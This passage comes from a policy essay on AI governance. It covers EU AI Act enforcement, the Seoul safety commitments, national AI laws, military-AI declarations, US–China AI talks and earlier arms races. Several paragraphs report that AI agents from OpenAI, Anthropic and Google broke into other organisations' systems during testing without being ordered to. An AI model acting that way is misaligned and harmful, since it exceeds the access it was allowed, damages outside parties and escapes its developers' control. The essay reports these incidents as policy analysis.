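Signing also brought commercial benefits. The European Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more predictable enforcement. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US government accused the Commission of forcing US companies to sign. The timing suggests that the law was the main reason companies signed. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the legal duties began. A separate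 EU code on labelling AI-generated content had about 190 signatories by the end of July 2026 (CADE, *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*), shortly before the duty to label began on 2 August.

xAI's choice is harder to explain by convenience alone. A company that wanted only an easy relationship with the regulator would have signed everything. xAI accepted the safety chapter and rejected the other two, perhaps because it agreed with the safety rules or because they required little that it was not already doing.

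### What the signatories changed

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, includes transparency scores for 39 models. The 18 models from companies that had signed the Code scored 27.6 on average, and the other 21 scored 26.3.

| Subject of the documentation | Signatories | Non-signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Use and deployment | 63 percent | 47 percent |
| Distribution and access | 77 percent | 85 percent |
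| Training and data | 45 percent | 51 percent |
| Computing power and energy | 6 percent | 17 percent |

Signatories were more open than non-signatories about how people should use their models and less open about how they had made them. This is weak evidence against the Code, because more of the non-signatories release their model weights, and a developer can hardly do that without describing the model. The comparison also leaves out how open the signatories were before they signed. Much of the information the AI Act requires goes to regulators or business customers, so a company could disclose more to them without publishing anything new.

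The safety chapter should have more effect outside Europe than the other two. A company that tests a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it in the EU does not need to repeat the test for Americans, so everyone benefits from the European rule. But Anthropic had a safety framework nearly two years before the Code appeared, and other signatories had already promised one, so the Code may have turned an existing practice into a duty. That would still matter, since a company can abandon a practice more easily than a legal duty. However, there is little public evidence that any signatory changed a model or delayed a release outside Europe because of the Code.

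By early February 2026, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others had joined a task force in which the AI Office coordinates guidance and research on the Code (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force*). Regular contact is one way professional standards spread, but it is too early to tell whether these meetings have had that effect.

The Act also affects organisations that build no models. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a study of four African countries, distinguishes four kinds of exposure. The Act may apply to an organisation directly, a European customer may write the Act's requirements into a contract, or European buyers may expect proof of good AI governance before they do business. The fourth kind, the only one that depends mainly on reputation, is the scrutiny a regulated organisation may attract for its use of AI even where it is unclear whether the Act applies.

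### The first use of the EU's powers

On 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself and order a company to correct problems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

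The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. The duty to publish these summaries had existed for a year by then, although developers have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market in August 2025.

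Two of the requests concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape while a company is still testing them. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these documents insufficient.

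Lawyers dispute the AI Office's authority in this case because the Act exempts research. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, also say the Act does not cover research, testing or development. But Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that it applies from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, The New Indian Express). If the lawmakers are right, the Act does not cover the stage at which these agents escaped. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a similar incident in which Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a test.

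The Commission says the Act has already made companies give information to regulators, but has not said which companies or what they provided. If American developers are telling European regulators how they contain their models in the United States, European law has changed conduct outside Europe. The reason would again be market access, since the Commission can fine these companies and bar them from selling in Europe.

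Control over market access also gives the EU less reliable power over AI than it did over cars and chemicals. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that the American government restricted the distribution of Anthropic's Mythos abroad, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiations before it could test the model. The EU can threaten to exclude a product only if the seller wants to bring it to Europe, so the threat has no force when the American government keeps the most dangerous models at home.

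The AI Office is also small, with about 125 employees. Its evaluation unit had 36 when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Benifei supports the law but thinks this is far too few.

### Whether the EU retreated

A week before these powers took effect, the EU postponed another part of the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) lists the new dates for systems the Act calls high-risk, which include software for hiring staff and AI in medical devices.

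| Part of the AI Act | Position after the Omnibus |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent | New, in force since 2 December 2026 |

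The reason for the delay matters. A moral leader's example is unlikely to last if it gives up its own rules because its rivals have none. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, arguing that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Worries about Europe's competitiveness also played a part in the debate. The EU had already shelved separate rules that would have made it easier to hold AI providers liable for harm.

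The EU began enforcing its rules for frontier models on time but postponed its rules for hiring software and medical devices. That choice does not look like a response to an arms race, because a government that feared losing a race to build the most powerful AI would relax the frontier-model rules first.

The difference in who bears the cost of each set of rules may explain this better. Most companies that build frontier models are American, so the rules for those models cost Europe relatively little, while the high-risk duties fall on thousands of European manufacturers and employers. The EU therefore postponed the duties that would cost its own economy the most, which weakens its claim to moral leadership even though most of the Act survives. The likely cause is ordinary economic competition, possibly combined with badly prepared standards. There is little sign of a security dilemma.

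The EU still tightened its rules during the same negotiations by adding the ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. This ban may have more effect outside Europe than the Act's original bans. According to William Fry, ways to comply include removing harmful images from the training data and training a model to refuse. Both change the model itself, so a separate version for other markets would be expensive, whereas a developer could easily switch off an output filter outside Europe.

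The European Commission still claims on its page *AI Act* that the law positions Europe to play a leading role globally. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, promised in autumn 2026 to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance. The EU also backs a proposal by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries have signed, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Those 22 countries are about 11 percent of United Nations members. Finnemore and Sikkink's tipping point would require about 64 countries, probably including the United States and China.

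### The promises made in Seoul

The spread of safety frameworks is better evidence that example can influence developers. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies from several continents promised to publish policies on severe risks from their models. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. Twenty companies eventually signed the commitments.

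No law required these promises. At least 12 companies had published or announced a framework by November 2025, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites frameworks from American companies, NAVER in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, so companies under very different governments have adopted the practice.

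The example came largely from another company, Anthropic, which published its policy in September 2023, eight months before the summit. Governments later put the idea into the EU's Code and a Californian law. States helped by giving companies an occasion to make public promises and a deadline that others could check. But states did not first accept such a limit themselves, so the case is better evidence that norms spread by example than that states can exercise moral leadership.

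Many of the frameworks commit companies to little. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The standard was demanding for such a young industry, and the scores cover only the written frameworks, not the companies' conduct.

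The wording is a more serious problem than the scores. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" drastic steps such as a pause, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have broken a promise. Several companies measured their models' risk relative to that of competitors' models. If one company releases a dangerous model, such a clause lets the next company release an equally dangerous one because it adds little risk, so standards can fall everywhere without anyone breaking a rule.

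Some companies also weakened their frameworks in later versions without a clear explanation. The best-known case is Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause in 2026. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates AI companies' voluntary commitments as failing four of six tests of good governance and strained on the other two. It notes that nobody could hold OpenAI to account when, in 2024, it dissolved a team working on how to control superintelligence. The Seoul promises therefore spread to companies that were not bound by any law and led many of them to write a policy, but companies kept the promises poorly once doing so became burdensome.

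### Laws that resemble the EU's

Several other governments have since passed laws on advanced AI. The largest fines differ enormously.

| Law | Main duty for developers of the most advanced models | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks, under the AI Office's supervision | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation |
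| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Assess and manage risks | 30 million won, about $20,000 |

California's law resembles the EU's Code because both rely on safety frameworks. But American companies had invented these frameworks before either existed, so both probably drew on the companies' work. They also differ in important ways. The Code requires a company to submit its framework to a regulator, while California requires it to publish one. California's law also explicitly covers models that a company uses only internally, while it is disputed whether the EU's Act does.

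Many frontier developers have their headquarters in California, so the state regulates them directly and does not need to influence them by example. Under its law, a company can face a fine for breaking its own framework, which perversely makes a precise promise legally riskier than a vague one. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

New York is a clearer case of one jurisdiction following another. Before the RAISE Act became law, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. Companies prefer one set of rules to two, and New York had no reason to fear that a safety rule would make it vulnerable to California. California's example therefore spread under much easier conditions than those between the United States and China. Illinois has regulated hiring software differently from the EU, by amending its civil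 rights law. Since January 2026, employers there may not use AI that discriminates and must tell people when they use AI in decisions about jobs. The EU treats such software as a high-risk product that its maker must document and test before sale.

South Korea's law is closer to the EU's and appears to have borrowed its structure. It singles out "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care and hiring, and requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative. But it seems much weaker than the EU's law, because it has no list of banned uses, its fines are tiny, and the government promised not to impose them for at least a year.

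The Korean law took effect on 22 January 2026, and South Korea kept its rules for high-impact AI when the EU postponed its own. A country that had followed the EU only to please Brussels would have had a good excuse to wait. This is slight evidence that South Korea really accepts the rules, though it also gives up little by keeping a rule with such small fines.

### Chinese developers and China's own influence

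Three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, made the Seoul promises. None had published a safety framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Five of the other 17 signatories had not published one either.

Many larger Chinese developers made their safety promises in China. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry association. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams and test their models for dangerous behaviour. Companies had made similar promises in Seoul seven months earlier. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, with thresholds similar in kind to those of American companies.

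European market access does not explain these steps well. The companies made their promises to their own industry and government, and the major Chinese developers did not sign the EU's Code even though signing would have made selling in Europe easier. Chinese researchers had probably learned from foreign colleagues and published policies, as the theory of professional standards predicts. But the Chinese government had its own reasons to want controllable AI, and a promise to a state-approved association may reflect relations with the government more than foreign example. Neither document is good evidence that a Chinese company has delayed or cancelled a model for safety.

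China also regulated some uses of AI before the EU did. It has required labels on realistic synthetic images and voices since January 2023, and it extended the requirement to AI-generated content more widely in September 2025, 11 months before the EU's labelling rules took effect. China's earlier start does not show that the EU copied it, because the European Commission had already proposed labels for deepfakes in April 2021, and both governments faced the same problem at about the same time.

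Chinese rules affect users abroad more directly, through Chinese models. Beijing requires generative AI to respect its limits on political speech, and developers train their models accordingly. A foreign company that downloads such a model also gets the trained refusals, whatever its own country's laws on free speech. In early 2025, DeepSeek's R1 avoided questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre even when users ran it on their own computers.

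This resembles the de facto Brussels effect, except that the limits spread through free downloads rather than a large market. It is also weaker when a second version is cheap to make. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer such questions and released the result for anyone to use. Developers who download the original still pass Beijing's limits on to their users, often without knowing it.

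## What states have agreed on military AI

Governments have dealt with military AI through declarations open to any state, United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and, since 2024, understandings between the American and Chinese presidents. None of these has produced a binding treaty, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to military systems. The existing laws of war still apply, so an army may not deliberately attack civilians, whether a person or a machine picks the target.

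### The American declaration and the three summits

In February 2023 the United States presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It published a revised version that November, which dropped a promise to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. The declaration has no legal force, but states that endorse it promise to review AI weapons for legality, make senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems thoroughly and keep the ability to switch off any that behave unexpectedly. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The United States gave up little by proposing it, because the Pentagon had applied similar rules to its own autonomous weapons since 2012.

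At about the same time, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit ended with a legally non-binding document that states could endorse. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, compares support for the three documents.

| Summit | Document | States endorsing it | United States | China |
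|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | more than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | more than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 by mid-2026 | No | No |

Only 35 of the 85 countries that met in A Coruña, Spain, signed the joint declaration on military AI that day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Others joined later, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45 countries. The list includes Pakistan but not India, and Ukraine but not Russia, so even a state in a bitter rivalry can accept such principles before its rival does.

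Accepting them probably didn't require either country to give up a weapon. According to REAIM (2026), AI that advises commanders should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". But each state decides for itself how much human involvement is appropriate, depending on circumstances such as the risks, the benefits and how tired the operators are. The more practical recommendations are to keep records that investigators can follow after an accident, certify each system for a particular use and consider ways for rivals to communicate in a crisis. REAIM (2026) also warns that AGI or superintelligence could arrive before anyone knows how to test it.

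Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies than before, according to The Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that, according to delegates, tension between the United States and Europe made some countries hesitate to sign anything jointly. Either explanation could account for the fall in support, but not for China's refusal, since China had already declined to sign in Seoul. The United States led on the subject for about one administration, endorsing the first two documents under Biden and refusing the third under Trump.

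The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which passed resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. The resolutions brought in states that had not attended the summits, but they are not binding.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

A person who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, when or where. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that this makes it harder to obey the rules that protect civilians, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Governments have discussed the problem for 13 years, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols already restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a new protocol.

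States met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide their next step on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts had already agreed on what rules might contain, but not on whether they should be legally binding. Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formally negotiating a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Diplomats said that Russia's procedural objections forced the conference to cancel some formal sessions, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

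The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. States have so far committed only to more work, and a single objection could still block a protocol in 2028.

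In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee that called for negotiations. Lack of support is therefore not the obstacle, since about 84 percent of UN members voted in favor, far more than the third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to start spreading quickly. However, the vote does not yet limit any state's military, and many of the 163 have no autonomous weapons to give up. A ban would most need to include the states that objected in Geneva.

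Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). A country can evidently depend on drones to survive and still want limits on them. But Ukraine may have expected Russia to block any protocol, in which case its support committed it to nothing.

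In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It also defined the unacceptable kind so narrowly that few weapons would qualify. For example, a weapon would have to be impossible to switch off once it had started.

Some observers and former officers think that if the talks fail again, states should be ready to negotiate outside the convention, where Russia would have no veto. The resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it, though it could stigmatize the weapons elsewhere. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Its proposal would let a navy keep guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, so major powers would have less reason to refuse it than a total ban.

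### Human control of nuclear weapons

The clearest agreement between the United States and China covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must control that decision. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, the White House published the statement and an official Chinese summary repeated the point.

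The statement does not provide for inspections or penalties. It also does not cover the information a leader would act on. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, a human would still make the decision, but it would be based on false information.

The United States, Britain and France had already made the same promise in 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. American officials then urged China and Russia to match it. This is the best case that states can influence each other by example in military AI, because three states publicly committed themselves before a rival did, and the rival later accepted the same limit. But the promise required very little sacrifice. No leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war by accident, and a country whose submarines would survive a first strike gains little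 by retaliating a few minutes sooner. China could have accepted the limit out of self-interest, whatever the other three had promised.

Nuclear-armed states are also unwilling to make human control of nuclear use a binding obligation. An expert commission linked to the REAIM summits recommended a binding agreement on it, but the A Coruña document left this out. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. These states seem content to follow the principle as national policy without being bound by it.

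Unofficial talks may have helped prepare the Lima statement. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have brought American and Chinese experts together to discuss AI and security. Diplomats call such meetings Track 2. Participants can try out ideas without committing their governments. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, highlighted this dialogue at A Coruña when it discussed good ways to build confidence between rivals.

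The Track 2 experts began meeting more than four years before the two governments held their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Those talks reportedly did not cover nuclear decisions, so the Lima statement probably had other origins, possibly the Track 2 meetings or direct requests from American arms control officials. The order of events does not show which mattered more.

### A channel for AI incidents

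In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start government talks on AI, which the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes as the first under Trump's administration. In Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

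Both governments described the dialogue and the channel in similar terms, but they differed over what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American phrase, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'*, and it kept calling the talks the AI Dialogue. The White House had reported as a joint decision what Beijing treated as an American preference. Although the name itself hardly matters, this discrepancy is a reason for caution about agreements that only one side has announced.

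Fear of an accident is the most likely reason for the channel. By September OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government health portal without anyone ordering them to. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how, if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, either government could assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. With a direct channel, Washington could at least tell Beijing quickly that an agent had escaped.

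Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe the incident was an accident, since a government that had ordered an attack would say the same thing. Evidence such as the agent's logs would help, but sharing them might reveal how a leading American model works. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

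Triolo also thinks each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and employ technical staff to handle the reports. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and wants both leaders to be told quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems. The September announcement settled none of this, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

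The theories of self-interested restraint depend on leaders who fear losing control of a superintelligence. The channel reflects a much narrower fear, of a war that neither side intended. Trump has dismissed warnings of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax", and he told reporters after the September summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". A government with that attitude can still want to prevent an unintended war. The channel serves that purpose without slowing either country's development of AI, which is probably why the two countries could agree on it.

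Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation difficult. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to approve talks, but he considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future.

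### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and Trump announced "joint guardrails". The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is more general.

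| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humans must take part in military decisions that AI makes, and AI must not act alone in "major military actions" | AI must always remain under human control, with no mention of military use |
| Safety | The two countries will set up "joint guardrails" | The two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent safety risks |
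| Status | An agreement between the presidents | Something that Xi said they should do |

Xinhua reported agreements on other matters, including an action plan for the two sides' relationship, so the absence of any military agreement on AI from its report is notable. Xi had made a similar appeal for human control at the White House in September, as DNA's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reports, so his wording in Shenzhen was not a concession to Trump. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account has Trump calling for cooperation on AI but describes no safety mechanism.

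According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. He may have reported the conversation accurately, but without a shared text, Beijing could later deny having promised anything about its armed forces, and neither army has a rule to follow.

Bessent also described the agreement in more than one way. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a single drone's choice of target. He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under that version, a general could approve an operation once and leave a thousand drones to choose their own targets. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the same question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike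 or only the whole operation.

Even requiring a person to approve each strike might provide little human control. In the war with Iran, the Maven system made possible a pace of more than 1,000 targets in a day. At that pace, one officer approving every target would have at most 86 seconds for each, without sleeping. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how much human involvement is enough, which operations count as major or how anyone would check compliance.

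The United States could show that it meant the promise by writing it into law. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability in military uses of AI, but Congress has not passed them, according to Frudd. A law would be harder to abandon than a remark on television, and Chinese officials could read it.

Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That meeting was the next obvious opportunity to agree on a text. But Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so a rule for the whole group looked less likely than one between the United States and China.

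That same week, American diplomats in Geneva were opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons. This is compatible with the Shenzhen promise if the United States objects to international law more than to the principle of human control, or if the promise was so vague that it committed the country to nothing.

### Whether limits on use can survive competition in capability

Bessent insisted that keeping humans involved in military action has "nothing to do with competition". He is right that the two can be separate, since a country can build the world's best targeting system and still require an officer to approve its targets. But the competition continues. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports.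 Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an enemy does.

Requiring human approval restricts how military AI is used, but it also reduces the AI's capability by slowing it down. The RAND model of the AI race can show what happens as that delay becomes a greater disadvantage. Suppose two evenly matched armies are at war, victory is worth 12 and defeat 4, and removing human approval adds an expected harm of 1 to both sides through mistakes and escalation. If an army that keeps human approval still has a 45 percent chance of beating one that does not, a country that removes approval while the other keeps it gains only 0.05 × 8, or 0.4. That is less than the harm,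 so each side will keep the rule if it trusts the other to do so.

Suppose that faster machines reduce the careful army's chance of winning to 25 percent. A country then gains 2 by removing approval, which is more than the harm, so it has a reason to break the rule even if its rival keeps it. The trust dilemma has become a prisoner's dilemma, although neither government's intentions have changed. In this example, that happens when the careful army's chance of winning falls below 37.5 percent.

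The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is much more likely to last than a general rule requiring human approval for military action. A state with survivable nuclear forces gains little from launching faster and could be destroyed if it launches by mistake. In a battle between drone swarms, the slower side could lose within minutes, and each mistake does far less damage than a mistaken nuclear launch. A human approval rule is even harder to keep in air and missile defence, because a missile may arrive before an operator can react.

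A limit on use is also difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell from the outside whether a drone waits for an officer's approval. An army could keep the approval step in peacetime and remove it with a software update on the first day of a war. The records that the A Coruña document recommends could show afterwards who approved a strike, but only if a government shared them with its enemy.

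Some violations would be visible if states agreed on definite limits instead of a general principle. For example, two governments could promise never to let AI alone launch an attack on each other's nuclear command centres or early-warning satellites. Such attacks would be rare and conspicuous, and neither side could easily dismiss one as a minor breach. Liao thinks commanders under pressure will come to rely on machine recommendations unless their governments define which decisions people must make. He also points out that officials still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and wants them to work these out "before paying a terrible price".

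## What earlier technology races and renunciations show

Governments raced to build dangerous technologies long before AI, and a few gave one up while their rivals still wanted it. Historians have read many of the rivals' private papers, which nobody can yet do for Washington and Beijing. The main points to compare are who moved first, what states lost by holding back, how useful the technology was in war, whether anyone could check compliance, how rivals responded, and whether the limit lasted.

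### The naval race between Britain and Germany

Germany started the naval race with Britain on purpose. Its navy laws of 1898 and 1900 were meant to produce a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the plan, thought such a fleet would force Britain to accept Germany as an equal world power. The historian Dirk Bönker explains in 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race* that Britain's naval planners worried more about France and Russia than about Germany until after 1906. By then Britain had launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it made older ones nearly obsolete, including Britain's own. Germany planned to build three such large ships a year from 1906, and four a year from 1908.

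In 1909 many people in Britain suspected that Germany was secretly building ships faster than it had announced, while Germans feared a surprise attack. Britain ordered a large number of ships and raised taxes to pay for them. The German government found it much harder to raise taxes, and a growing number of critics wanted to spend the money on the army instead. By 1914 Britain had 45 of the new ships built or under construction and Germany had 26, four short of the two-thirds Tirpitz wanted.

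The race slackened because Germany could not afford to keep up with Britain and had powerful enemies on its land borders. The two governments tried several times to agree on a limit but never did. Britain wanted to keep its superiority while spending less, and Tirpitz was able to block any deal that accepted that superiority. Winston Churchill, who ran the Royal Navy from 1911, proposed a "naval holiday", a year in which neither country would start building new battleships. Maurer (2014) considers this a serious and persistent attempt to end the competition, which Berlin dismissed as nonsense. Bönker calls such talk propaganda by that stage. Churchill may have been sincere, but a holiday would also have preserved Britain's lead. Beijing makes the same objection to Amodei's slowdown.

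Battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreign observers could watch, so verification was not the obstacle. Public feeling was a bigger problem. Shipbuilders wanted orders, navy leagues campaigned for more ships, and launches became patriotic festivals, so a politician who proposed fewer ships seemed to want a weaker nation. Bönker doesn't think the race caused the decision to go to war in 1914, but he thinks the hostility it created left diplomats less room to prevent war.

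### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control atomic energy everywhere and that violators face automatic punishment. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the plan called for the United States to eliminate its own stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb.

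Washington and Moscow disagreed about who should take the first risk. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* explains that Washington would reduce its arsenal in stages, each only after the matching stage of international control was working. Moscow wanted a ban on the bomb before serious negotiations. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, described the American plan as a way to keep the U.S. monopoly.

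The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, reports that in November 1946 he approved a Soviet call for permanent international inspection, after the Americans had pointed out that Moscow's proposals included none. But the crash programme to build a bomb that he had ordered in August 1945 continued throughout the talks. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet Union, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. The UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none on 31 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from going further. The United States kept enlarging its arsenal, as the Department of Energy's *international control* notes.

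Washington offered to make an enormous sacrifice, but only after everyone else had accepted inspection. This was bargaining rather than moral leadership, so the plan's failure does not show that leading by example would have failed. Gromyko's recollection suggests that it would have failed, at least with Stalin.

### The hydrogen bomb and the advice of 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists, led by Edward Teller, wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which they expected to be up to 1,000 times as powerful as an atomic bomb. The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, what it should do.

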